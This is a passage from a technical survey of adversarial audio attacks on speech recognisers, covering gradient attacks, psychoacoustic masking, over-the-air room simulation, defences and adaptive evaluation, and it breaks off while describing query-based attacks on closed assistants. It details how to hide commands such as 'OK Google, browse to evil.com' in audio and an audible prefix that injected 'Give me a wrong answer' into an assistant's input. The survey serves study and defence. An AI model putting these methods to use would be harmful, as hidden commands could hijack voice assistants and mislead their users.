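The gradient attacks of 2017 could make a neural recogniser's transcript wrong, but forcing a chosen sentence was much harder. Houdini, a method from that year, could only steer the transcript toward phrases that sounded like the original. In January 2018 Carlini and Wagner removed this limit for DeepSpeech by slightly altering recordings of speech or music so that the model transcribed a sentence they chose.

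### Changing a recording step by step

As in other white-box attacks, a program calculates the loss for the target sentence, uses its gradient to adjust the audio samples, and repeats. Carlini and Wagner's version also gradually makes the perturbation quieter.

The program first searches for a perturbation under a high loudness limit. Once DeepSpeech outputs the target sentence, the program lowers the limit and continues from the perturbation it has found. It stops when it can no longer make DeepSpeech output the sentence within the limit.

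Carlini and Wagner also tried a shortcut that works on images, a single larger change in the direction of the gradient. It could cause errors but could not produce a chosen sentence, because the gradient is reliable only near the starting point. The full attack took up to 5,000 steps and about an hour on one graphics card.

The researchers tested 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten target sentences for each, and produced the target transcript every time. The perturbation averaged −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the speech's amplitude. Its level varied widely, with 95% of results between −45 and −15 dB. At −15 dB the perturbation has about 18% of the speech's amplitude, so some samples were probably much noisier than average.

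Some target transcripts required louder perturbations than others. Making DeepSpeech hear sentences in clips of classical music required a perturbation of −20 dB on average, and producing the maximum of 50 characters per second required −18 dB. Making it transcribe nothing required less than −45 dB, because the attacker only has to suppress sounds that are already there.

The altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone. The attack therefore threatened services that accept audio files, but not yet smart speakers.

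### The CTC loss

DeepSpeech outputs probabilities for one frame at a time, but the attacker needs a single number for the whole sentence. Many sequences of symbols lead to the same sentence once the decoder has merged repeats and deleted blanks. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) adds up the probabilities of all these sequences, which are called paths:

P(t) = Σ p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · pₙ(πₙ), summed over all paths π that reduce to t

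CTC loss = −log P(t)

Here pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of the path's symbol in frame i. Suppose a recording has only two frames, the only symbols are "a" and the blank (–), and the target is "a". Three paths produce it: "aa", "a–" and "–a". If "a" has a probability of 0.2 in each frame, the blank has 0.8 and the target's total probability is

0.2 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36

If the attacker alters the audio so that "a" has a probability of 0.6 in each frame, the total becomes

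0.6 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.84

With natural logarithms, the loss falls from 1.02 to 0.17. In a real recording, DeepSpeech chooses among 28 symbols in each of 50 frames a second, which gives about 10⁷² paths for one second of audio. That is too many to list, so software reuses partial sums instead.

The same example shows why an attack can work with one decoder and fail with another. If "a" has a probability of 0.45 in each frame and the blank has 0.55, the total for "a" is almost 0.70, so a decoder that compares whole phrases picks "a". Greedy decoding picks the more likely symbol in each frame, which is the blank both times, and outputs nothing.

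The CTC loss also makes the perturbation louder than necessary. When "a" has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding already outputs it, but the loss keeps falling as the probability rises, so the program keeps changing the audio for no benefit. Carlini and Wagner added a second stage that fixes one path and stops optimizing a frame once the desired symbol is more probable than any other. (Their published formula reverses the two probabilities.) This reduced the average perturbation to −38 dB, but the results were only reliable against greedy decoding.

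### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

Whether people hear a perturbation depends partly on masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in frequency and time. For example, a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 Hz raises the level that another tone near 1,000 Hz must reach to be heard, but has little effect on distant frequencies. MP3 compression discards details of a recording based on masking, and an attacker can use the same effect to choose where to put a perturbation.

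In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used hearing thresholds from MP3 compression in an attack on Kaldi. They calculated how loud a change could be at each moment and frequency of the original recording before people were likely to notice it. The attack then made smaller changes wherever the perturbation came close to that threshold. It also searched for the timing of the target sentence that best fitted the original sounds.

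Staying near the thresholds made the attack harder. The researchers measured the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means success. After 500 rounds of optimisation, the rate was 1.4% without the thresholds, 64% with them, and 36% with both the thresholds and better timing.

The paper's headline success rate of 98% appears to come from a looser test, which allowed up to 5,000 rounds and let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by as much as 40 decibels. In the strictest setting, up to 9 of 100 attempts failed, and some of the perturbation still exceeded the thresholds because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

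In a listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings in a soundproofed room. The alterations did not affect what they understood. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered recordings, and nobody made out the hidden sentences. Another group compared altered speech, music and birdsong directly with the originals. They could often hear a difference and usually rated the originals' sound quality higher, although one altered recording of birds came close.

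Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used masking against Lingvo, a recogniser from Google that writes its transcript one token at a time. They considered only masking between frequencies and added a penalty to the attacker's loss:

penalty = average over all frequencies k of max(level of the perturbation at k − threshold at k, 0)

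If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a perturbation of 45 decibels adds 5 to the sum, while one of 35 adds nothing. The program first finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, without applying the penalty. It then removes the size limit and applies the penalty, increasing its weight while the attack works and reducing it when the attack fails. The final perturbation can be fairly strong where the speech hides it.

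The attack made the speech recognition system Lingvo output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. None of the altered recordings still produced the target sentence when room echoes were simulated.

Qin and colleagues then asked 80 people online to judge recordings through headphones. They compared the masked samples with samples made by Carlini and Wagner's method.

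| Result | Original | Masked | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Listeners judged it identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Listeners picked the original as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard a masked sample on its own did not notice anything unusual. In a direct comparison, they picked the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. "Imperceptible" is too strong, but a victim would rarely have the original to compare it with.

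### Targeted attacks on Whisper

Whisper is robust to ordinary noise because OpenAI trained it on a large amount of varied audio. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, showed that it is still vulnerable to noise optimised to cause errors. The largest model had a word error rate of 32.6% with random noise as strong as the speech, and 45.3% with optimised noise at less than a fiftieth of the speech's amplitude.

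They also tried to make nine versions of Whisper transcribe "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The standard attack had difficulty with the first token of the transcript, so they doubled that token's weight in the loss. The attack then succeeded on 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, and on 82% for the largest. There were only 17 recordings, so 82% means 14 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 96%. The perturbations were stronger for the larger multilingual models. The researchers said they would count only perturbations at least 30 dB below the speech, but those for the largest model averaged 26.6 dB below it, so they cannot have applied this rule throughout.

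These attacks were digital, and each perturbation worked on only one recording, which is enough for some purposes. Olivier and Raj suggest that if a website uses Whisper to screen uploaded audio, an attacker could alter a harmless recording so that Whisper transcribes it as hateful content.

Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, removed the need to know the recording in advance. They optimised a sound of about one second that an attacker places before any speech. Like the sound that Raina and colleagues used to silence Whisper, it exploits the end token. The model writes the attacker's sentence and then the end token, so it never transcribes the speech that follows.

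In digital tests with the same target sentence, this worked on 83.9% of recordings for Whisper-large-v3 and 95.9% for the faster large-v3-turbo, both much newer than the models that Raina and colleagues silenced. Liu and colleagues made only one prefix for each model in this test, so the rates measure how well that prefix worked on different speech, not how often an attacker could force other sentences. They needed each model's weights. Their results for replacing the whole transcript include no CTC models, which have no end token to exploit.

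In a second version of the attack, the model outputs a chosen phrase and then transcribes the speech as usual. This version also worked on CTC models. On Whisper-large-v3, "Give me a wrong answer" appeared at the start of 92.6% of transcripts, though about a fifth of the words after it differed from the normal transcript. In a demonstration, an open-source assistant received this instruction along with a question about the capital of the United States and answered "Albuquerque".

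Unlike a masked perturbation, the prefix is a separate sound that people can hear. Liu and colleagues made some versions resemble a phone notification or a car horn, and got them to work from a loudspeaker 10 to 20 centimetres from a laptop. Listeners rated them less natural than real background sounds.

### Predicting the speaker's next words

An attacker who wants to tailor a perturbation to live speech has to create it before the speaker says the words it will cover. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, try to predict those words with a language model. Their June 2026 attack is untargeted, meaning it is designed to cause as many errors as possible rather than produce a particular transcript.

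The program takes the first few seconds of speech, transcribes them and uses Meta's Llama 3 to predict how the text will continue. A neural network then uses the sound, the transcript and the prediction to produce a three-second perturbation, 20 dB quieter than the speech. The researchers tested this on audio files with Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that uses CTC. The table gives word error rates after the program had processed one second of speech. Without an attack, the rate was about 2%.

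| Delay before the perturbation starts | With predicted text | Sound only | One fixed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16.3% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| 1 second | 18.9% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

The paper's main result, 35.6%, is for zero delay, but the program takes about 0.6 seconds on average to produce a perturbation. With a delay of half a second or one second, it did only slightly better than a fixed perturbation prepared in advance.

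The reason the text helps is also unclear. When the researchers replaced the prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words, the error rate without delay fell to 23.5%. If knowing the words in advance were the main advantage, the transcript should have worked at least as well as the prediction. The comparison with a conventional attack with access to the whole recording is weak too. That attack reached an error rate of only 17.0%, although it could in principle have found the same perturbation as the new method, so the researchers probably did not optimise it fully.

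The perturbations were not made for Whisper-small and had almost no effect on it. This result does not show how well Whisper would resist perturbations trained against it.

### General defences

Most defences try to disrupt the perturbation without damaging the speech. Compression does this by discarding detail. When Schönherr and colleagues converted their altered recordings to MP3, Kaldi no longer transcribed the attacker's sentence correctly, but it did not transcribe the original sentence correctly either.

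Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the audio before transcription, which weakens finely tuned perturbations. Olivier and Raj tested it on Whisper-base against an untargeted attack. The right amount of noise reduced the word error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised it on normal speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. More noise made both results worse. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only perturbations with limited total energy, which excludes many attacks.

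A temporal-consistency check transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript. The two should nearly match for ordinary speech. A perturbation optimised on the whole recording may stop working when the software cuts the recording in half, which would reveal the attack. The check should be able to detect the *GhostPrefix* attack, since removing the first second would restore the real transcript. But the same cut would remove the beginning of some genuine sentences, so the software needs to allow for small differences.

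Adversarial training changes the model instead of the audio. Developers search for weights W that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation of a given size:

minimise over W: average over recordings of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

Finding the inner maximum is itself an attack, which developers have to repeat throughout training. Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes on one A100 graphics processor to run a 200-step attack on Whisper-medium for a single recording. Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio make up 81.6 million 30-second segments. At two minutes each, attacking every segment once would take one processor about 310 years. Developers can use fewer steps or less audio, but the model learns to resist weaker or less varied attacks. It may also remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack, such as Liao and colleagues' vocoder attack.

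Filtering removes sounds that people cannot hear or do not need. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) suggests that a low-pass filter could be effective against a sound that suppresses part of Whisper's transcript. A more selective filter could use masking to remove everything below the hearing threshold, which is where Schönherr and colleagues try to hide their perturbations. It would not work against an audible prefix that sounds like a car horn. Schönherr and colleagues expect that training a recogniser on MP3 audio would force attackers to make audible changes but would not remove the vulnerability.

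### When the attacker knows the defence

All these defences look better if researchers test them only on samples made before the defence existed. An optimised perturbation often works by a narrow margin, so almost any change to the audio can break it. An attacker who knows about the change can include it in the optimisation. If D is the defence and r stands for its random choices, such as the noise it adds, the attacker's problem becomes

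minimise over δ: average over r of L(F(D(x + δ, r)), t) + c · ‖δ‖

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against an attacker whose program searches for a perturbation that produces the target transcript even after the defence has processed the audio. To pass a temporal-consistency check, which transcribes part of the recording separately, the attacker would add a second loss so that this part also produces the matching piece of the target sentence. If the software chose where to cut the recording at random, the attacker would average the loss over many possible cuts.

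Carlini and Wagner ran an early test of this kind, with added noise as the defence. Noise too weak to affect normal transcripts broke their original samples. They then defeated the defence by optimising a sample over many random versions of the noise. The new sample survived noise at −30 dB, although its perturbation was about 10 dB stronger. Liu and colleagues, who added noise while optimising some of their prefixes, likewise report that steady noise barely reduced the success rate. Short clicks and claps, which they had not included in the optimisation, reduced it noticeably, but Liu and colleagues give no figures and did not test prefixes optimised to withstand these sounds.

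Surviving MP3 compression required a larger increase in the perturbation. Compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input often has no effect on the output, and the gradient can't be used to find a better perturbation. Carlini and Wagner got around this by running the compression normally but calculating the gradient as if compression had left the audio unchanged. This was accurate enough to produce samples that survived compression, with perturbations about 15 dB stronger, or 5.6 times the amplitude. Starting from their average of −31 dB, that would put the perturbation at about 16% of the speech's amplitude, which people are much more likely to notice. They do not say how many recordings they tested this way, so both increases are rough estimates.

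The need for a louder perturbation matters only if it prevents the attack in practice. The louder sound may reveal the attack to someone listening closely to a recording, but not to a service that transcribes thousands of uploaded files without anyone listening. Adaptive tests are also only as strong as the attacker's optimisation. Olivier and Raj do not say whether their attack on the smoothed model accounted for the added noise, so the 35.6% error rate may understate what a better-informed attacker could achieve.

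## Playing altered audio through a room, from 2018

Playing an altered recording aloud changes it much as a randomised defence would. Carlini and Wagner's samples from January 2018 stopped working when played this way. But in the same month, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported in *CommanderSong* that they had hidden commands in songs and that Kaldi recognised them when the songs were played aloud. Kaldi combines a neural acoustic model with a separate search for words. Later researchers tried to make such attacks work on other models, in rooms they had never measured, and with noise that was harder to hear.

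### What playback changes

Loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others. To isolate this effect, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Metamorph*, played tones to four phones from half a metre away in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb almost all echoes. The phones responded in broadly similar ways, but between 2 and 4 kHz, for example, the response varied by 6 decibels on an iPhone 8 and by 3 on a Samsung Galaxy S7. The equipment alone was enough to break Carlini and Wagner's attack. When the researchers played samples made with that method in the chamber, every transcript contained wrong characters.

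In a room, sound also reaches the microphone by bouncing off walls and furniture. At half a metre, the direct sound is much stronger than these echoes. At 8 metres the difference is smaller, and the echoes noticeably strengthen some frequencies and cancel others. Carlini and Wagner's samples never worked at that distance. DeepSpeech gave the same transcript when the researchers only made a file quieter, so the loss of volume was not the cause.

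Background noise disturbs quieter sounds more easily, though. Chen and colleagues mixed noise into their files and found that almost every character survived if the attack was more than 26 decibels louder than the noise. Between 22 and 26 decibels, other people's voices disrupted the attack more than music or engine noise did.

The attacker also doesn't know where the recogniser will cut the recording into frames. If a new frame starts every 160 samples, the cuts can fall in 160 different ways, and a perturbation tuned to one of them may fail with the others. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) deals with this by shifting the audio by a random amount at each step of the optimisation.

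### Echoes as a convolution

A room impulse response describes how a room changes sound on its way from a source to a microphone. It is the recording that a single sharp click would produce, a list h of M numbers that give the strength of the direct sound and of everything that arrives after it. If x is the signal that the attacker plays and w is background noise, the microphone records approximately

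y(n) = Σ h(k) · x(n − k) + w(n), summed over k from 0 to M − 1

The sum is called a convolution, written x ∗ h. It adds up delayed and weakened copies of the signal. Take the signal [1, 0, −1] and a room with h = [1, 0.5], which means that one echo arrives a sample later at half strength. Without noise, the calculation is

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
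| Echo | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Recording | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The recording is one sample longer than the original, and its second value is no longer zero. The same room also strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. A steady signal 1, 1, 1, … settles at 1.5, because each echo adds to the next sample. The fastest possible alternation, 1, −1, 1, −1, …, settles at a strength of 0.5, because each echo partly cancels the next sample.

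Real impulse responses are much longer. At 16,000 samples a second, sound travels about 2 centimetres between samples, so an echo whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives about 160 samples late. Engineers describe how long echoes last by the reverberation time, which is the time sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, or to a thousandth of its amplitude. With a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds, the response takes about 6,400 samples to fall that far.

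The convolution acts on the original audio and the perturbation separately:

(x + δ) ∗ h = x ∗ h + δ ∗ h

Altered audio combines ordinary speech with a finely tuned signal added by the attacker. Recognisers can still transcribe ordinary speech fairly well when it echoes. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, Lingvo's word error rate on unaltered speech rose from 4.5% to 15.4%. But echoes distort the attacker's signal, so samples optimised as files fail when played through a room.

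### Optimising over many rooms

An attacker who had measured h could include it in the optimisation and prepare a perturbation for that exact position in that room. This usually requires access to the room, and the measurement is out of date once somebody moves the device. The common remedy is to search for a perturbation that works on average over many rooms:

minimise over δ: average over h and w of L(F((x + δ) ∗ h + w), t) + c · ‖δ‖

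The attack on a clean file is the special case with no noise and the single response h = [1], which leaves the signal unchanged. A program cannot calculate the average over every possible room, so it uses a sample of room responses. It can take these from a collection of measurements or simulate them from a room's dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

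The attacker still needs a gradient, and convolution is easy to differentiate because it only multiplies and adds. Changing the signal at sample m changes the recording at sample n by h(n − m) times as much. In the example above, raising the first sample by 0.1 raises the first two samples of the recording by 0.1 and 0.05. In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) therefore added the room to the recogniser as an extra first layer during optimisation and removed it afterwards. They took the idea of averaging from image recognition, where other researchers had 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle.

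### Why surviving a room takes more noise

A perturbation that works in every room must also work in the most difficult one. If r(h) is the size of the smallest perturbation that works in room h, then

size of a perturbation that works in all rooms ≥ largest r(h)

Suppose the attack needs a very high tone to reach the microphone at strength 1. In a room without echoes, the attacker can play the tone at strength 1. The room with h = [1, 0.5] halves the tone, so the attacker must play it at strength 2. A perturbation meant for both rooms therefore needs strength 2, twice what the room without echoes requires.

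Ettenhofer and colleagues found a similar drawback. Their perturbations were on average 22.7 decibels weaker than the speech without simulated rooms, but only 15.6 decibels weaker with them, so simulating rooms made their amplitude about 2.3 times as large.

### Commands hidden in music

Yuan and colleagues chose songs because people play them everywhere and expect to hear more than one sound in them. Their program runs a song and a recording of the spoken command through Kaldi's acoustic model and compares the outputs. It then alters the song until the model's output lets Kaldi transcribe the command. To prepare the song for playback, the program adds a general model of loudspeaker and background noise, without simulating particular rooms. An attacker can hide the command several times in one song, since it only has to be recognized once.

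The researchers made more than 200 such songs and reported success rates of 100% when the songs were fed in as files and 96% when they were played over the air. Chen and colleagues' comparison of attacks lists a rate of only 78%, at a distance of 1.5 metres. None of the more than 200 people in Yuan and colleagues' listening study identified a command, but Yakura and Sakuma (2018) report in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* that about 65% noticed abnormal noise. They also note that the perturbation was always less than 2 decibels weaker than the song, so it had at least 79% of the song's amplitude. Schönherr and colleagues add that the attack had to be adjusted to the loudspeaker and recording device.

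Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech in October 2018. They hid "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. Their program limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, simulated echoes with 615 measured impulse responses, and added random noise. In a meeting room, they played the clips from half a metre away and broadcast them to a portable radio. DeepSpeech transcribed the phrase exactly in all ten attempts by each method, for each of the six combinations of clip and phrase.

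These perfect scores come from a search. For each combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed. A version that works 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of passing 20 attempts in a row, so a few of several hundred could pass by luck. An attacker would also need access to the room, or one like it, to run this search.

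The perturbations were between 0.2 and 13.4 decibels weaker than the music. The 0.2-decibel difference was for "ok google" in the Bach clip, where the perturbation was almost as strong as the cello. Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, which they compared to birds in the background or a bad phone connection. Nobody heard the hidden phrase, and even with eight phrases to choose from, at most 2 of the 25 people who heard a clip picked the right one.

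Yakura and Sakuma also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With the frequency limit and random noise but no simulated echoes, "hello world" still worked over the air, but the perturbation had to be about 4 decibels stronger than the music. With simulated echoes, it could be 9 to 12 decibels weaker than the music. A perturbation that survives a room is still louder than one made for a file, but simulating the room means the attacker doesn't have to rely on loudness alone.

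### Rooms the attacker has never entered

In 2019 Qin and colleagues tried to make the Lingvo speech recogniser transcribe full target sentences. They optimised perturbations over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 other simulated rooms. Lingvo transcribed the exact target in 63% to 65% of tests, depending on how loud they allowed the perturbation to be. When they also used masking, the rate fell to 50%.

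Masking had worked well for audio files, but it worked less well for samples designed to survive playback in a room. In those samples, 83% of listeners heard noise with masking and 100% without it, compared with 6% for the unaltered recordings in the same test. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples did not fully work in a real room.

*IMPERIO* tested altered audio in real rooms. Schönherr and colleagues used simulated box-shaped rooms, with walls 2 to 15 metres long, to alter speech so that Kaldi would output the text they chose. They then played up to 20 samples five times each in a laboratory with adjustable echoes, placing the loudspeaker and microphone about 3 metres apart. The table shows the word error rate against the attacker's text (lower is better for the attacker) and the number of samples that Kaldi could transcribe exactly as intended. The columns compare simulated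 responses that covered 0.03 and 0.5 seconds of echo.

| Reverberation time of the real room | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 42.2%, 5 of 20 | 33.3%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 seconds | 68.9%, 1 of 20 | 42.0%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 seconds | 91.6%, 0 of 20 | 68.7%, 2 of 20 |

Longer responses helped most in the room with the longest echoes, but the perturbations also became about 4 decibels stronger. With masking and the shortest reverberation time, at best 2 of 20 samples worked. Two of 20 also worked in a lecture room, and one each worked in a meeting room, in an office, and from outside the office with the door open. The researchers argue that an attacker can prepare many samples and needs only one that works. This is true if the attacker can find out beforehand which one works, or can play several without raising suspicion.

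Chen and colleagues got much higher success rates against DeepSpeech in the same year. They used 370 impulse responses from public collections, none of them measured at the test site. At first, the resulting perturbation worked within a metre, succeeded about 60% of the time at 2 metres and failed beyond that. They suspected that it depended too much on peculiarities of those impulse responses.

Their solution was to train a second neural network, D, to recognise which of 21 environments a simulated recording came from. The program then looked for a perturbation that produced the target text but confused this network:

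minimise over δ: (loss of DeepSpeech on the target) − β · (loss of D on the environment)

Because of the minus sign, the optimization favours perturbations that D misclassifies, and β sets the weight of this term. Together with a term that penalizes transcripts that a little noise could change, this made the attack much more reliable. It never failed within 5 metres, and it succeeded 90% of the time at 6 metres and 50% at 8. With a wall or partition in the way, it succeeded at least 85% of the time at 11 of 20 positions.

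The researchers played every sample 100 times at each position, so the percentages are precise for those samples but are weaker evidence about new ones. They recorded the sound on phones and passed the recordings to DeepSpeech, but did not test the phones' own assistants. Success was close to 100% on an iPhone 8 and a Galaxy S7, but only 50% to 65% on a cheaper Nexus 5X. Targets were also limited to about ten characters per second of audio, a fifth of what DeepSpeech can output.

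A second version of *Metamorph* makes the perturbation resemble a background sound, such as music or birdsong, and removes its least important parts. Its success rate was above 90% at distances up to 3 metres but only 5% at 8 metres, and it mostly failed behind obstacles. Fifty volunteers compared samples from both versions with the originals. They heard a difference in 88% to 98% of cases, but in at least 98% of those they did not think any words had changed. They blamed the noise on equipment, such as a cheap loudspeaker, about nine times out of ten. In a separate test without a direct comparison, they judged up to 42% of the altered samples to be originals, compared with 89% of the real originals.

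### Altering someone else's speech

In all these attacks the attacker plays the whole recording, so the perturbation stays aligned with the speech or music around it. In AdvPulse, a 2020 attack by Zhuohang Li and others, the attacker instead plays only the perturbation, while another person is talking. As with the ultrasound attack VRIFLE, the attacker doesn't know the words or their timing. If someone speaks for two seconds, a half-second perturbation can start at any of about 24,000 samples.

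AdvPulse treats the delay as another unknown to average over. In simplified notation, with τ for the delay and δ_τ for the delayed perturbation, the program solves

minimise over δ: average over x, τ and h of L(F(x + δ_τ ∗ h), t) + c · ‖δ‖

Here x ranges over many recordings of speech. At each step the program mixes the same short sound into different recordings at different moments, then adjusts the sound to produce the target more often. The resulting sound lasts less than a second and doesn't need to line up with particular words, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the words, which Xie and colleagues tried to do. The attacker can also make the sound resemble ones that people expect in the surroundings.

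However, AdvPulse attacked a speaker recognition system and a model that recognises a small set of command words, which are much simpler targets than a system that transcribes free speech. Both choose from a fixed list, so a short sound only has to change which entry they choose. Replacing a whole sentence, as *Metamorph* does, would require controlling many words in a row while the victim's speech kept interfering.

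### Does it help to know the room?

Schönherr and colleagues tested whether knowing the room helps an attacker by narrowing the range of simulated rooms to ones similar to their laboratory. With speech as the original audio, this made the attack less accurate, raising the word error rate from 42.2% to 65.0%. They concluded that an attacker does not need to know the room and that a general attack is more likely to succeed.

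Their counts of exact successes don't support the second conclusion. Across speech, music and birdsong, the general and adapted methods each produced 6 working samples in total. The adapted rooms also had ceilings at least 3 metres high, while the real ceiling was about 2.8 metres, so the narrower range excluded the actual room.

Ettenhofer and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. They attacked a recogniser from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain with four target sentences of four to nine words. Their algorithm handles echoes and masking in a single optimisation, and a neural network generates new impulse responses at every step. The attack that simulated echoes without masking reached a word error rate of 37% in simulated rooms. It did far worse in a small real office, where the error rate was about 95% at half a metre and 99% at 3 metres, and it never produced a complete target sentence.

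The researchers then varied only the range of reverberation times in the simulation, for the target "please open the door":

| Simulated reverberation time | Word error rate in the real office |
|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 seconds | 86.7% |
| 0.3–0.4 seconds | 78.0% |
| 0.4–0.5 seconds | 74.8% |
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 81.4% |
| 0.4–0.8 seconds | 95.0% |

With the best range, 8.4% of attempts produced the exact sentence, and 2 of the 50 recordings worked every time. (Ettenhofer and colleagues compare this with results they attribute to Schönherr and colleagues' 2018 paper, but the office figure they quote comes from *IMPERIO*.)

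This result does not show that matching the office's true reverberation time helps, because the researchers never measured that time and instead inferred it from the range that worked best. It does show that an attacker benefits from being able to try several versions in the room. The two studies also used different recognisers and equipment, and Schönherr and colleagues narrowed the range of room sizes as well. The studies therefore leave open how much an attacker gains from knowing the reverberation time.

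Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that the relative position of the loudspeaker and microphone matters more than the room. They optimised one set of samples with 128 impulse responses from a single simulated room, changing only the positions, and another with 128 responses from different rooms. In simulated tests, the word error rates were almost the same, at 48.6% and 47.8%. More variety did help, as generating new responses at every step lowered the rate to 10.7%. But in the real office, both sets of samples had error rates above 99%, so only the simulated results support the idea about position.

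### Still audible in 2026

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, March 2026) treats making over-the-air attacks hard to hear as an open problem. Its attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 simulates the frequency limits of loudspeakers and microphones, echoes in more than 700 rooms, and random shifts in time, and it includes all the rooms in every step. Protopopov played the resulting audio ten times from a portable loudspeaker, recorded it with a laptop, and counted exact transcripts.

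| Version | Exact target | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, no masking | 0 of 10 | 44% |
| All steps, with some masking | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| Masking, without loudspeaker and microphone limits | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Masking, without time shifts | 1 of 10 | 24% |
| Masking, without simulated rooms | 0 of 10 | 87% |

A result of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the small differences between versions mean little. The word error rates are more informative and suggest that simulating rooms is by far the most important step.

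Protopopov was surprised that masking made the attack more effective, since it restricts the perturbation. But the program took 11.5 hours to make the masked version and one hour to make the unmasked one, so the extra optimisation could explain the improvement instead. He could not make the perturbation inaudible, because the number of steps grew exponentially as he increased the weight on masking. Listeners still perceived the best version as noise. He does not give the target phrase or the distance from the laptop, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

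### Which properties have been combined

The table compares attacks meant to produce any transcript the attacker chooses. Their success rates are not directly comparable, because some measure repeated attempts with selected samples and others measure how many samples worked at all.

| Attack | Model | Target | Setting | Success | Audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | Short commands | Real, 1.5 m | 78% or 96% | About 65% of listeners noticed noise |
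| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | 2–3 words | Real, 0.5 m | 100% after selection | 32–56% noticed something abnormal |
| Qin and colleagues, masked | Lingvo | Full sentences | Simulated | 50% | 83% heard noise |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Arbitrary text | Real, 1–6 m | At most 5 of 20 samples | Perturbation 3–8 dB below speech, without masking |
| Chen and colleagues, quieter version | DeepSpeech | Up to 10 characters a second | Real, 3 m | Over 90% | Listeners heard a difference in 88–90% of cases |
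| Ettenhofer and colleagues, masked | SpeechBrain | 4–9 words | Real, 0.5 m | 0% | 94% judged not clean |
| Protopopov | Wav2Vec 2.0 | One phrase | Real | 4 of 10 attempts | Still heard as noise |

Targeted attacks have worked over the air since 2018, and *IMPERIO* and *Metamorph* showed in 2020 that the attacker does not need to measure the room first. *Metamorph* provides stronger evidence of this at a distance of several metres, although its main tests were in one office building. *IMPERIO* covered more kinds of room but used few samples.

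Whether these attacks are also inconspicuous depends on the definition. If listeners only have to miss the hidden command, the quieter version of *Metamorph* combined all four properties at up to 3 metres. If the audio must sound unaltered, none of the attacks in the table combined all four in a real room. This stricter standard is easier to meet when the attacker gives up one of the other goals. Qin and colleagues came close to it using audio files rather than playback in a room. Liao and colleagues' 2026 attack stayed easy to understand over the air but did not produce a chosen transcript.

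The definition matters less if nobody is in the room or if people ignore a bad recording, and more if the attacker needs several attempts, since each one gives a listener another chance to notice. All the attacks in the table were also white-box attacks on openly available models, not closed commercial assistants.

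## Attacks on closed commercial assistants, from 2020

Most attacks that survived playback in a room needed the model's weights, which Apple, Amazon and Google do not publish for their assistants. Without them, an attacker cannot calculate gradients for Siri or Alexa. The attacker can instead query a service many times and search for audio that works, train a substitute model on the service's answers, or optimise the audio on other models and hope that it also works on the assistant.

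### The cost of searching by query

An attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one audio sample at a time and checking whether the target phrase becomes more likely. One second of audio has 16,000 samples, so a single step would take about 16,000 queries. It is cheaper to change everything at once in random directions. If p stands for the numbers the attacker can change, L for the loss and u₁ to u_K for the random directions, then

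gradient ≈ (1 / σK) · Σ L(p + σuₖ) · uₖ, summed over k from 1 to K

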